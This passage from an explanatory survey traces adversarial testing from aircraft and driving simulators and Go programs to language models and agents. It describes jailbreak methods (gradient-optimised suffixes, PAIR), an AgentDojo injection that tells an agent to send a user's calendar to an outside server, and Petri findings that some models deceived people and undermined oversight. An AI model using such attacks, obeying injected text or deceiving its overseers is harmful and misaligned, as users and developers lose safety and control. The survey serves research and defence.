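4. The simulator registers a collision, gives the adversary 100 and ends the episode.

The adversary, which uses Q-learning, then updates $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the reward from action $a$ in state $s$:

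$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0, the first collision raises it to 10 and the second to 19. A move that leads to this position brings no reward itself, but its estimate also rises because the position now has a positive estimated value. Over many episodes, the adversary learns the earlier moves that lead to a collision as well as the final one.

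In a realistic simulator, an adversary rewarded only for collisions produces many useless results. An oncoming car can always swerve into the target's lane at the last moment, and engineers learn little from a crash that no driver could have avoided.

### Likely failures of an aircraft system

Adaptive stress testing, first proposed in 2015, also rewards the adversary for keeping events probable. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

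At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance $x$, which in these experiments was how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's instructions. Its reward is

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, which lets the adversary distinguish a narrow miss from a wide one. $p(x\mid s)$ is the probability of the disturbance $x$ in state $s$, according to a statistical model of real flights. Summing $\log p(x\mid s)$ over a sequence of disturbances gives the log-probability of the whole sequence.

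Suppose two ten-step encounters both end in a near-collision. In the first, every manoeuvre has a probability of 0.5, so the logarithms of the probabilities add up to about −7. The second has nine such manoeuvres and one with a probability of one in a million, for a total of about −20. The adversary earns a higher reward for the first. If the bonus for causing a failure is large enough, the adversary looks for any failure first and then for a more likely one.

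The prototype was compiled software that did not expose its internal state, so Lee and colleagues let the adversary control only the seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation, and engineers can replay every failure exactly.

The adversary found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. These figures do not estimate how often aircraft would nearly collide in service, because the adversary was steering towards failure and the starting positions made near-collisions likely. The search may also have missed near-collisions in the remaining encounters.

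The team reported the failures to the ACAS X developers. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to react, so the instruction sent one of them back towards the other. In three-aircraft encounters, all three sometimes received conflicting messages and failed to separate vertically. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. Other failures involved a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre just before two aircraft passed. Earlier warnings would prevent some of these but also cause more unnecessary alerts. This risk was probably higher in the simulator than in real flight, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that pilots receive before any instruction to climb or descend.

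Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the adversary for making only one of them fail. Among 27,000 flight paths from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 in which only ACAS X had a near-collision. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS did. Developers can use the same method to check whether a new version of a system has introduced faults.

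According to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, autonomous driving and language models.

### A car that provokes crashes

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) limited what the adversary could do in order to exclude absurd failures. They simulated two cars on a straight motorway. The adversary drove the front car, and the target, a neural network, drove the rear car and tried to stay two seconds behind. The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², within a fixed range of speeds. They chose limits that let the rear car avoid every collision, so any crash was the target's mistake. They note that in an earlier driving study that used adaptive stress testing, simulated pedestrians were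 at fault in most collisions.

The adversary's reward at each step depended on the headway $t_h$, which is the gap between the cars divided by the rear car's speed:

$$r=\min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\,100\right)$$

At 25 m/s, a gap of 50 metres is a headway of 2 seconds and gives a reward of 0.5. A gap of 5 metres gives 5, and a gap of 25 centimetres gives 100. Without the cap, the reward would grow without limit as the gap approached zero. This adversary is rewarded for every reduction in headway, so it can improve long before its first crash, whereas the adversary in the grid world gets no reward until it causes a collision.

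The team tested two controllers, one trained by imitating a simulated expert driver and the other by reinforcement learning. Each had already driven for ten simulated hours behind a car that followed scripted manoeuvres, including emergency braking, without crashing. The imitation-trained controller looked safer because its headway never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.1.

The adversary reversed this ranking. In 100,000 episodes, or more than 8,000 simulated hours, it caused 11,243 collisions, 11,227 involving the imitation network and 16 involving the other. The results differ from the scripted tests partly because of the amount of driving. Even at the speeds where the imitation network was weakest, the adversary needed an average of 245 episodes, about 20 hours, to cause its first crash.

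There were fewer separate faults than the 11,243 collisions, because in any one training run the adversary usually settled on a single way of causing crashes, a tendency called mode collapse. Different runs settled on different manoeuvres, so Kuutti and colleagues repeated the training to find more of them. The examples they describe all happened because the imitation network kept accelerating to close the gap when the headway was above two seconds, even if the car in front was braking hard.

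Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that an adversary learns nothing from most simulated driving. Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the dangerous ones. The trained adversaries controlled the surrounding traffic and made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do. The estimated crash rate is corrected for this. If a test makes a manoeuvre 1,000 times more common than it is on the road, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of one. The method made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also tested a real automated vehicle on tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

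### Training the driver against its adversaries

Kuutti and colleagues next tried to repair the imitation network. *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) describes how they trained it against adversaries that were themselves still learning. The network minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\mathcal{L}_A+\lambda\,\lvert a-a_{\text{orig}}\rvert$$

where $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the loss that the adversary tries to reduce, $a$ is the network's pedal action and $a_{\text{orig}}$ is what the original network would have done in the same situation. The second term penalises the network for drifting away from its ordinary driving, with a weight of $\lambda$. To test each repaired network, the team trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each:

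| Adversaries used to train the rear car | Average headway in ordinary driving | Collisions in ordinary driving | Average collisions with a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed, without the penalty for drifting | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One that kept learning | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 that kept learning | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
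| 25 that kept learning | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 that kept learning | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

Without the penalty, the car avoided every crash only by staying more than half a kilometre behind on average. With the penalty and one fixed adversary, it learned to handle only that adversary and crashed into new ones in almost every episode. Training against 25 adversaries that kept learning cut collisions by 90% and left ordinary driving unchanged. Training against 50 was less effective, probably because the team kept the total number of training episodes the same, so each adversary got less practice. Even the best network crashed in about 3% of episodes. All the tests were in simulation.

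Adversaries are also useful for testing fixes made by other means. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021), simple rules applied the brakes during training whenever the car got too close to the one ahead. The team then switched the rules off and tested small networks trained with and without them. The network trained without the rules crashed in all 120 ordinary test drives. The one trained with them did not crash in those drives or against the adversary, although at lower speeds the adversary got much closer to it.

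### Beating superhuman Go programs

The targets so far were fairly simple controllers, and a more capable system might have fewer weaknesses. An early study of adversarial opponents, *Adversarial Policies* (2019), used simulated humanoid players. In one game, the adversary was supposed to block a runner but won without standing up, because its behaviour caused the runner to make mistakes. These players were not very skilled, so the result was weak evidence about stronger systems.

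*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had trained by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning a move, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply, but it had no access to the weights.

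The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo's search took 4,096 steps, called visits, before each move, which is enough for it to play far better than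 any human. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring-shaped positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of this repair and two alternatives. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision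 transformer, which can relate distant parts directly.

| Go program | Win rate of earlier attackers | Win rate of newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | – | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 0% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
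| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Where a row gives two win rates for new attackers, each rate is for a different attacker. The repairs made some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. But every repaired program lost to some new attacker, and most of these attackers used another version of the ring trick. People defend equally well against all the versions and can hardly tell them apart, whereas KataGo had to learn each one separately.

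Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. But the attacks are hard to produce, and over nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The car in *ARC* was probably easier to protect because its network reads only three numbers and makes a single decision about the pedals, so there are far fewer ways to trick it than to trick a Go program.

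### Harm to ordinary behaviour

Adversarial training makes image classifiers lose some ordinary accuracy, and the effects can be worse in a robot, where a few wrong decisions can ruin a whole task. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person. A neural network turned the robot's laser scanner readings into movements. The team trained versions of the network with three levels of a mathematical guarantee that it would never choose to drive forward in certain situations with an object within 20 centimetres. Each level covered more situations than the one before.

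The network with ordinary training completed all seven test scenarios, which included driving around a table and through a narrow hallway. The three guaranteed versions completed five, four and none. With the first two, the robot failed only while moving forward, close to the situations covered by the guarantee. But an attacker could alter the ordinary network's scanner readings and make the robot drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away, which the guarantees ruled out. A second network, which read hand gestures from a camera, made two mistakes that wrongly switched the robot on or off. Adversarial training against very small image changes left the number of these mistakes at two, but training against changes twice as large raised it to 18.

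This was a small study of one robot, and the strictest guarantee may have been too demanding for the network, which chose the right movement only 57% of the time even on its training data. The penalty in *ARC* is a partial answer because it preserved ordinary driving, but that test was in a simulator, against another driver, and the sensors were not tampered with. Lechner, Amini and colleagues returned to the question in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), testing newer training methods on driving, navigation and gesture recognition. The methods helped a little, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

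### Searching for faults in the reward

A simulator can detect a collision or a lost game. For many other tasks, such as writing a useful summary, success depends on human judgement, so developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate the result. Another system then learns to earn high scores from this model, and any error in the scores can teach it bad behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model. If such an agent finds high-scoring behaviour that people judge to be bad, developers can add those judgements to the reward model's training data before another system learns to exploit the same error.

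## 2018–2024: models that write tests and find faults in other models

An adversary can expose a fault in a language model without a simulator, by asking a question that the model answers badly. The hard part is finding such a question. From 2018, researchers used models to select difficult questions for benchmarks, and from 2022 they also had language models write the questions.

### Filtering out the easy questions

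When people write the wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, they tend to leave hints in their style and word choice. A model can learn these hints and score well without understanding the questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used an adversary to remove such hints from a benchmark of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The model reads one caption and the first words of the next, then chooses among four endings. If a woman takes a seat at a piano, for instance, in the right ending she sets her fingers on the keys.

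The right ending usually comes from the real caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and the team chose among them by adversarial filtering:

1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. Train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, find wrong endings that the classifier easily rejects, and swap two per question for candidates that it finds more plausible.
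4. Split the questions again and repeat until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four simple models that mainly detected style, such as the length of an ending. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions and removed nonsensical endings. On the finished benchmark, the best model scored 59.2%, while five people voting together scored 88%.

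BERT, a language model from Google, soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT relied heavily on hints the filter had missed. When they trained and tested it on the endings without the first caption, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on complete questions.

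They then built a harder benchmark, HellaSwag, using stronger models to write and filter the wrong endings. OpenAI's GPT wrote them and BERT filtered them. They also added passages from how-to articles, where the endings could be longer. People answered 95.6% of the 70,000 questions correctly, and BERT answered 47.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The team expected future models to solve HellaSwag too, and proposed making a new set each time one was solved, with the best generator and filter available.

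### Writing questions against a current model

Filtering can only choose from what a generator has already written. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues instead had people write new examples that a particular model would get wrong. The task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. Each worker received a passage and one of these three labels, and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. A statement that the model misjudged counted only if at least two people agreed on its label.

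After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new examples and had the workers try to fool it. In round 1, 18.3% of the workers' statements led to confirmed errors by the model. In round 2, the share fell to 8.1%, and the average time to find an error rose from 199 to 355 seconds. Round 3 added news, fiction and transcripts of debates and trials, and the share was 8.6%.

BERT was the target in round 1, and versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa, were the targets in rounds 2 and 3. BERT's accuracy on each round's test questions shows what the new training data achieved:

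| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI, an ordinary NLI benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

BERT scored zero by design, because the test set contained only questions it had got wrong. Training on one round's questions helped with that round but much less with the next. After training on two rounds, BERT still scored at chance (33%) on the third. The new kinds of text in round 3 may partly explain this. Performance on ordinary questions hardly changed.

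*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website with four tasks. Confirmed model errors made up 33% of the examples in NLI, 34% in question answering, 35% in classifying text as positive or negative, and 44% in detecting hate speech. The models and interfaces differed between tasks, so these rates do not show which task is hardest. For hate speech, trained analysts wrote the examples over four rounds, and the team retrained the model after each round. The model's error rate fell, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so it had learned more than the answers to the analysts' examples.

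Dynamic benchmarks are expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for an older NLI benchmark, and the cost is likely to rise as models get harder to fool. Writers may also concentrate on the latest weakness while the model loses what it learned earlier, as the 2004 spam filter did. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing each new model on every earlier round and on good fixed test sets.

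### Hard in general, or hard for one model?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that finding questions a current model fails is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A benchmark made of the 200 questions that A misses would give A a score of 0% and B about 80%, although they are equally good. Developers could then top the leaderboard with a model that is different from A but no better. Keeping only the questions A misses may also remove every question about a skill that A has mastered, so the benchmark would not show whether a newer model lacks that skill.

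HellaSwag's results partly answer this objection. BERT had done the filtering and still scored higher than every other model tested. One older system fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag. When Zellers and colleagues filtered with a smaller version of BERT, a version three times as large scored 63%, well above the filter but far below people. In Adversarial NLI, the workers in rounds 2 and 3 faced a randomly chosen version of RoBERTa at each turn, so they could not rely on the quirks of a single network. The versions still scored below chance on the resulting questions, but they all had the same architecture.

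Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection that adversarial filtering can make a benchmark unfair to some models. They filtered four existing benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer from the model's internal representation of the text. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered the scores of all the models. On MNLI, most had scored 80% to 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when it shared its pretrained base with the filter. Human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining questions.

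A filtered benchmark is therefore good evidence that current models share a weakness, but it does not reliably show which model is better. Bowman and Dahl would keep ordinary benchmarks for regular comparisons and add occasional contests that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each system.

### A language model that writes the questions

Automatic attackers make such contests much cheaper. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The chatbot answered, and a smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, judged whether each answer was offensive. The team compared four ways of generating the questions:

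- **From an instruction alone.** They gave the model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list.
- **From examples.** They added five earlier questions to the instruction, favouring those that had produced offensive answers. A question whose answer the classifier scored at 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one scored at 0.1.
- **By supervised training.** They trained the model to imitate the questions that had already succeeded.
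- **By reinforcement learning.** They continued training from the supervised version and rewarded the model when the classifier judged the chatbot's answer offensive.

The simplest method produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, led to answers that the classifier flagged. Examples and supervised training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning raised it most. To stop the attacker from repeating itself, the team minimised a combination of two terms:

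$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the attacker earns more reward, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its choice of words has moved from its starting point. With $\alpha=0.3$, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". This is the same mode collapse that affected the simulated cars. With $\alpha=0.4$, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

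The number of failures counted depends on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 flagged answers would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues suggest having people or other classifiers check the flagged answers, and they warn that missed failures are worse because nobody looks at them again.

Of the questions that the human adversaries had written, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automatic method. The model therefore found more cases in which an innocent question drew an offensive answer. The team also changed the model's instruction to look for other faults, and found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own, repeated private text from its training data, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. In longer conversations, one offensive answer made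 further ones more likely.

### Searching with the gradient

Perez's attacker wrote ordinary questions that any user might ask. By contrast, the token-swapping attack from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) searches for a suffix to a forbidden request that minimises

$$L=-\log p(\text{agreeing opening}\mid\text{request}+\text{suffix})$$

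If a new suffix raises the probability of an agreeing opening from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. Models that begin by agreeing usually continue with the harmful content.

Earlier attacks on images could change every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the algorithm uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of these swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. This requires access to the model's weights and about 256,000 runs of the model per request.

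The attack succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The team also optimised one suffix for 25 requests at once, and it worked on 84 of 100 other requests to Llama 2.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can prepare suffixes on open models and use them against that model, as with the altered digits of 2013. Zou and colleagues tried this with 388 requests and counted a success if any of four suffixes worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 47.9% to Claude 1 and 2.1% to Claude 2. The rate was 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but they checked eight answers per prompt for that model. Without a suffix, none of the five models complied with more than 8% of requests. Transfer to OpenAI's models may have been easier because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Optimising for longer sometimes made transfer worse,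 because the suffixes became too closely fitted to the open models.

### Refining a prompt with a judge

In PAIR, one model writes a jailbreak and a second judges the target's reply. The method needs no access to the target's weights and far fewer queries. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran 30 parallel conversations for each harmful request, with up to three attempts in each. The attacker received the earlier prompts, replies and verdicts from its conversation, while the target received only the latest prompt. The search stopped at the first success or after 90 queries.

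On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests, with an average of 10 queries per success, while gradient search succeeded on 56%. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on only 4% and gradient search on 2%. Among closed models, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 73% to Google's Gemini Pro, but only 3% to Claude 1 and none to Claude 2.

| | Question-writing model | Gradient search | Attacker and judge |
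|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The target's answers | The weights of the target or a substitute | The target's answers |
| Number of queries | 500,000 in all, or 27 per failure found | About 256,000 per request | At most 90 per request |
| What it produces | Ordinary questions | Mostly unreadable strings | Readable prompts |
| Success on GPT-4 of attacks that worked on Vicuna | – | 4% | 27% |
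| Success on GPT-3.5 of attacks that worked on Vicuna | – | 57% | 52% |

The query counts in the table are not directly comparable. The question-writing model succeeded if it got any offensive answer, which is easier than getting help with a particular forbidden request. Gradient search runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, so a company watching its service would see only the finished suffix. With PAIR, the company would also see the failed attempts, because PAIR has to send them to the target.

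Chao and colleagues also compared six judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people 88% of the time, and Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, 76%. The team used Llama Guard because it raised few false alarms, but it missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks in this test. The true success rates may have been higher than reported as a result.

### HarmBench and the problem of comparing attackers

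Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded against Llama 2 56% of the time in their paper and 2% of the time in Chao and colleagues' paper. Both tests used the same model and the same amount of search, but they used different requests and different judges, and either difference could explain some of the gap.

Such discrepancies were common. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier work on automatic attacks had used at least nine test procedures, with little overlap between the methods compared in each. When judges looked for refusal phrases, changing the number of tokens the target generated could change the success rate by up to 30%, and Chao's team had capped answers at 150 tokens.

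HarmBench standardises the requests, the judge and the length of the answers, which is set at 512 tokens. It has 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 110 involve an image, and another 100 come with a background text, such as a personal profile for a manipulative email, so that a search engine could not easily provide the same help. Developers may use 100 of the 510 to tune an attack or defence, and the other 410 are held out for the final test.

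Because attackers and defenders may learn to exploit a judge's errors, Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on three kinds of misleading answer: a refusal followed by help, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many judges from earlier papers did badly. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench's judge, a language model trained for the purpose, agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does. For copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the target has reproduced the original.

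HarmBench tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every target, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. A developer who tests with only one attack can therefore get a misleading result. HarmBench takes a single answer to each prompt, with randomness turned off, so its scores do not measure what an attacker could achieve by asking repeatedly.

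### AgentDojo, a test bed for agents

*AgentDojo* (2024) provides simulated software in which a program can check whether an agent has really sent an email or moved money, which a judge that reads only text cannot tell. It covers office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack, and its first version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test pairs a user's task with a malicious one. For example, the user asks for a summary of unread emails, and an injected instruction tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The injection appears where untrusted text would normally be, in the body of an email or the contents of a file.

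After the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the email went out or the balance changed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids the unreliability of language-model judges. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as if the user had asked for it. If the agent cannot do the task even then, its failure to carry out the injection is weak evidence that it is secure.

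The environment is reusable, but its original attacks were fairly simple. CAISI wrote stronger attacks on Claude for the same environment. Researchers still use it to compare current models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, covers 13 models from six providers and two places where an attacker can put the injection.

### Automated auditors

HarmBench and AgentDojo start from human-written lists of harms. Many worrying behaviours, such as a model deceiving its user to finish a task, are harder to list in advance. In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, released Petri, a tool that uses an AI agent to explore such behaviour in a target model through long simulated conversations. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing what to investigate. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user and makes up the results of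 any tools the target calls. It can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else, as the aircraft adversary did with its simulator. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. In these tests, some models deceived people, undermined oversight, reported wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative or helped with misuse. Like the simulated near-collisions, these cases do not show how often the behaviours would occur in ordinary use.

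In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a researcher names one behaviour, and agents generate many scenarios that might bring it out. The tool then measures how often the behaviour appears in these scenarios and how severe it is. The release included results for four behaviours on 16 models. Bloom creates benchmarks, while Petri is mainly a way to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives two reasons for generating tests automatically: hand-made tests take a long time to develop, and they go out of date when they leak into training data or models become too capable for them.

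Bloom's scores correlate strongly with labels that the team assigned by hand, and they reliably separate ordinary models from versions trained to misbehave. However, scores can correlate with human labels without matching them. If a judge rated every transcript two points too severely, its scores would correlate perfectly with human ratings but still exaggerate the problem. Such a judge could rank models correctly but would be unreliable for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

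A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so a low score could reflect good behaviour or an unconvincing scenario. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the simulations more realistic to counter this, and added 70 seeds. Meridian Labs developed a later version, *Inspect Petri*, with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute. It has more than 170 seeds and a judge that applies the same written criteria to every transcript.

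Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri can also test whether fixes for misbehaviour work. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude search for training methods that would correct 10 kinds of misbehaviour in other models. For each kind, Claude found a method that improved scores on the benchmark it was working on without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked in Petri's conversations, which Claude had not used in its search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

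## 2022–2024: patching and hardening models with the attacks found

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but complies when the request is in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Its developers could block that exact string, which would stop one prompt. They could also train the model to refuse every harmful request in Base64, which would patch one class of attack. A hardened model would also refuse harmful requests in codes that nobody had tried on it.

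Patching and hardening differ in how far the repair generalises. A model trained on harmful requests encoded in Base64 might learn to recognise the harm, or it might learn only to be suspicious of Base64. In the second case, it would still fail on harmful requests in other encodings and might start refusing harmless Base64 requests. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried several ways of using attacks to repair models, but many of the repairs generalised less than they had hoped.

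### A filter for violent stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to harden a model for situations where a single failure could be catastrophic, so that good average performance is not enough. It used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next. A second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

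The team trained the filter on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new version after each:

| Source of the attacks | Training examples | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrasing the contractors' attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors using a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The contractors could see the filter's score, an estimated probability of injury, and submit a passage once it fell below 5%. The rewriting tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This method combined a gradient attack with a person who checked that the passage still described an injury.

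Contractors could still find failures in the final filter, but adversarial training had roughly doubled the time they needed. Compared with the original filter, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes by hand and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 of them injurious, the original and final filters each missed two. At that rate, either filter would miss about 20 injurious excerpts in a million. Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold, which rejected any continuation with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. The filter rejected a quarter of the harmless excerpts, but the story model could write another sentence, and raters saw almost no loss of quality. A system that has to answer a particular question may not have this option.

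The team later judged the project more harshly in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. They had hoped to build a filter that, as far as they could tell, never failed, and they regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the filter gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

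Redwood Research traced this partly to its instructions. It had asked contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had been killed the day before. The filter had seen few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries. Contractors also reused simple tricks, and the team updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the tool. The team suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the style of these attacks, which would make the improvement closer to a patch. The team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because it had used small models and made avoidable mistakes. It recommended many small rounds of attack and retraining, so that contractors would have to keep finding new tricks.

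### A detector trained against a paraphraser

With an automatic attacker, such rounds are cheap. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector of AI-written text this way, with a paraphraser as the adversary:

1. A language model continues the openings of human-written documents, which gives an AI text to match each human one.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the AI text.
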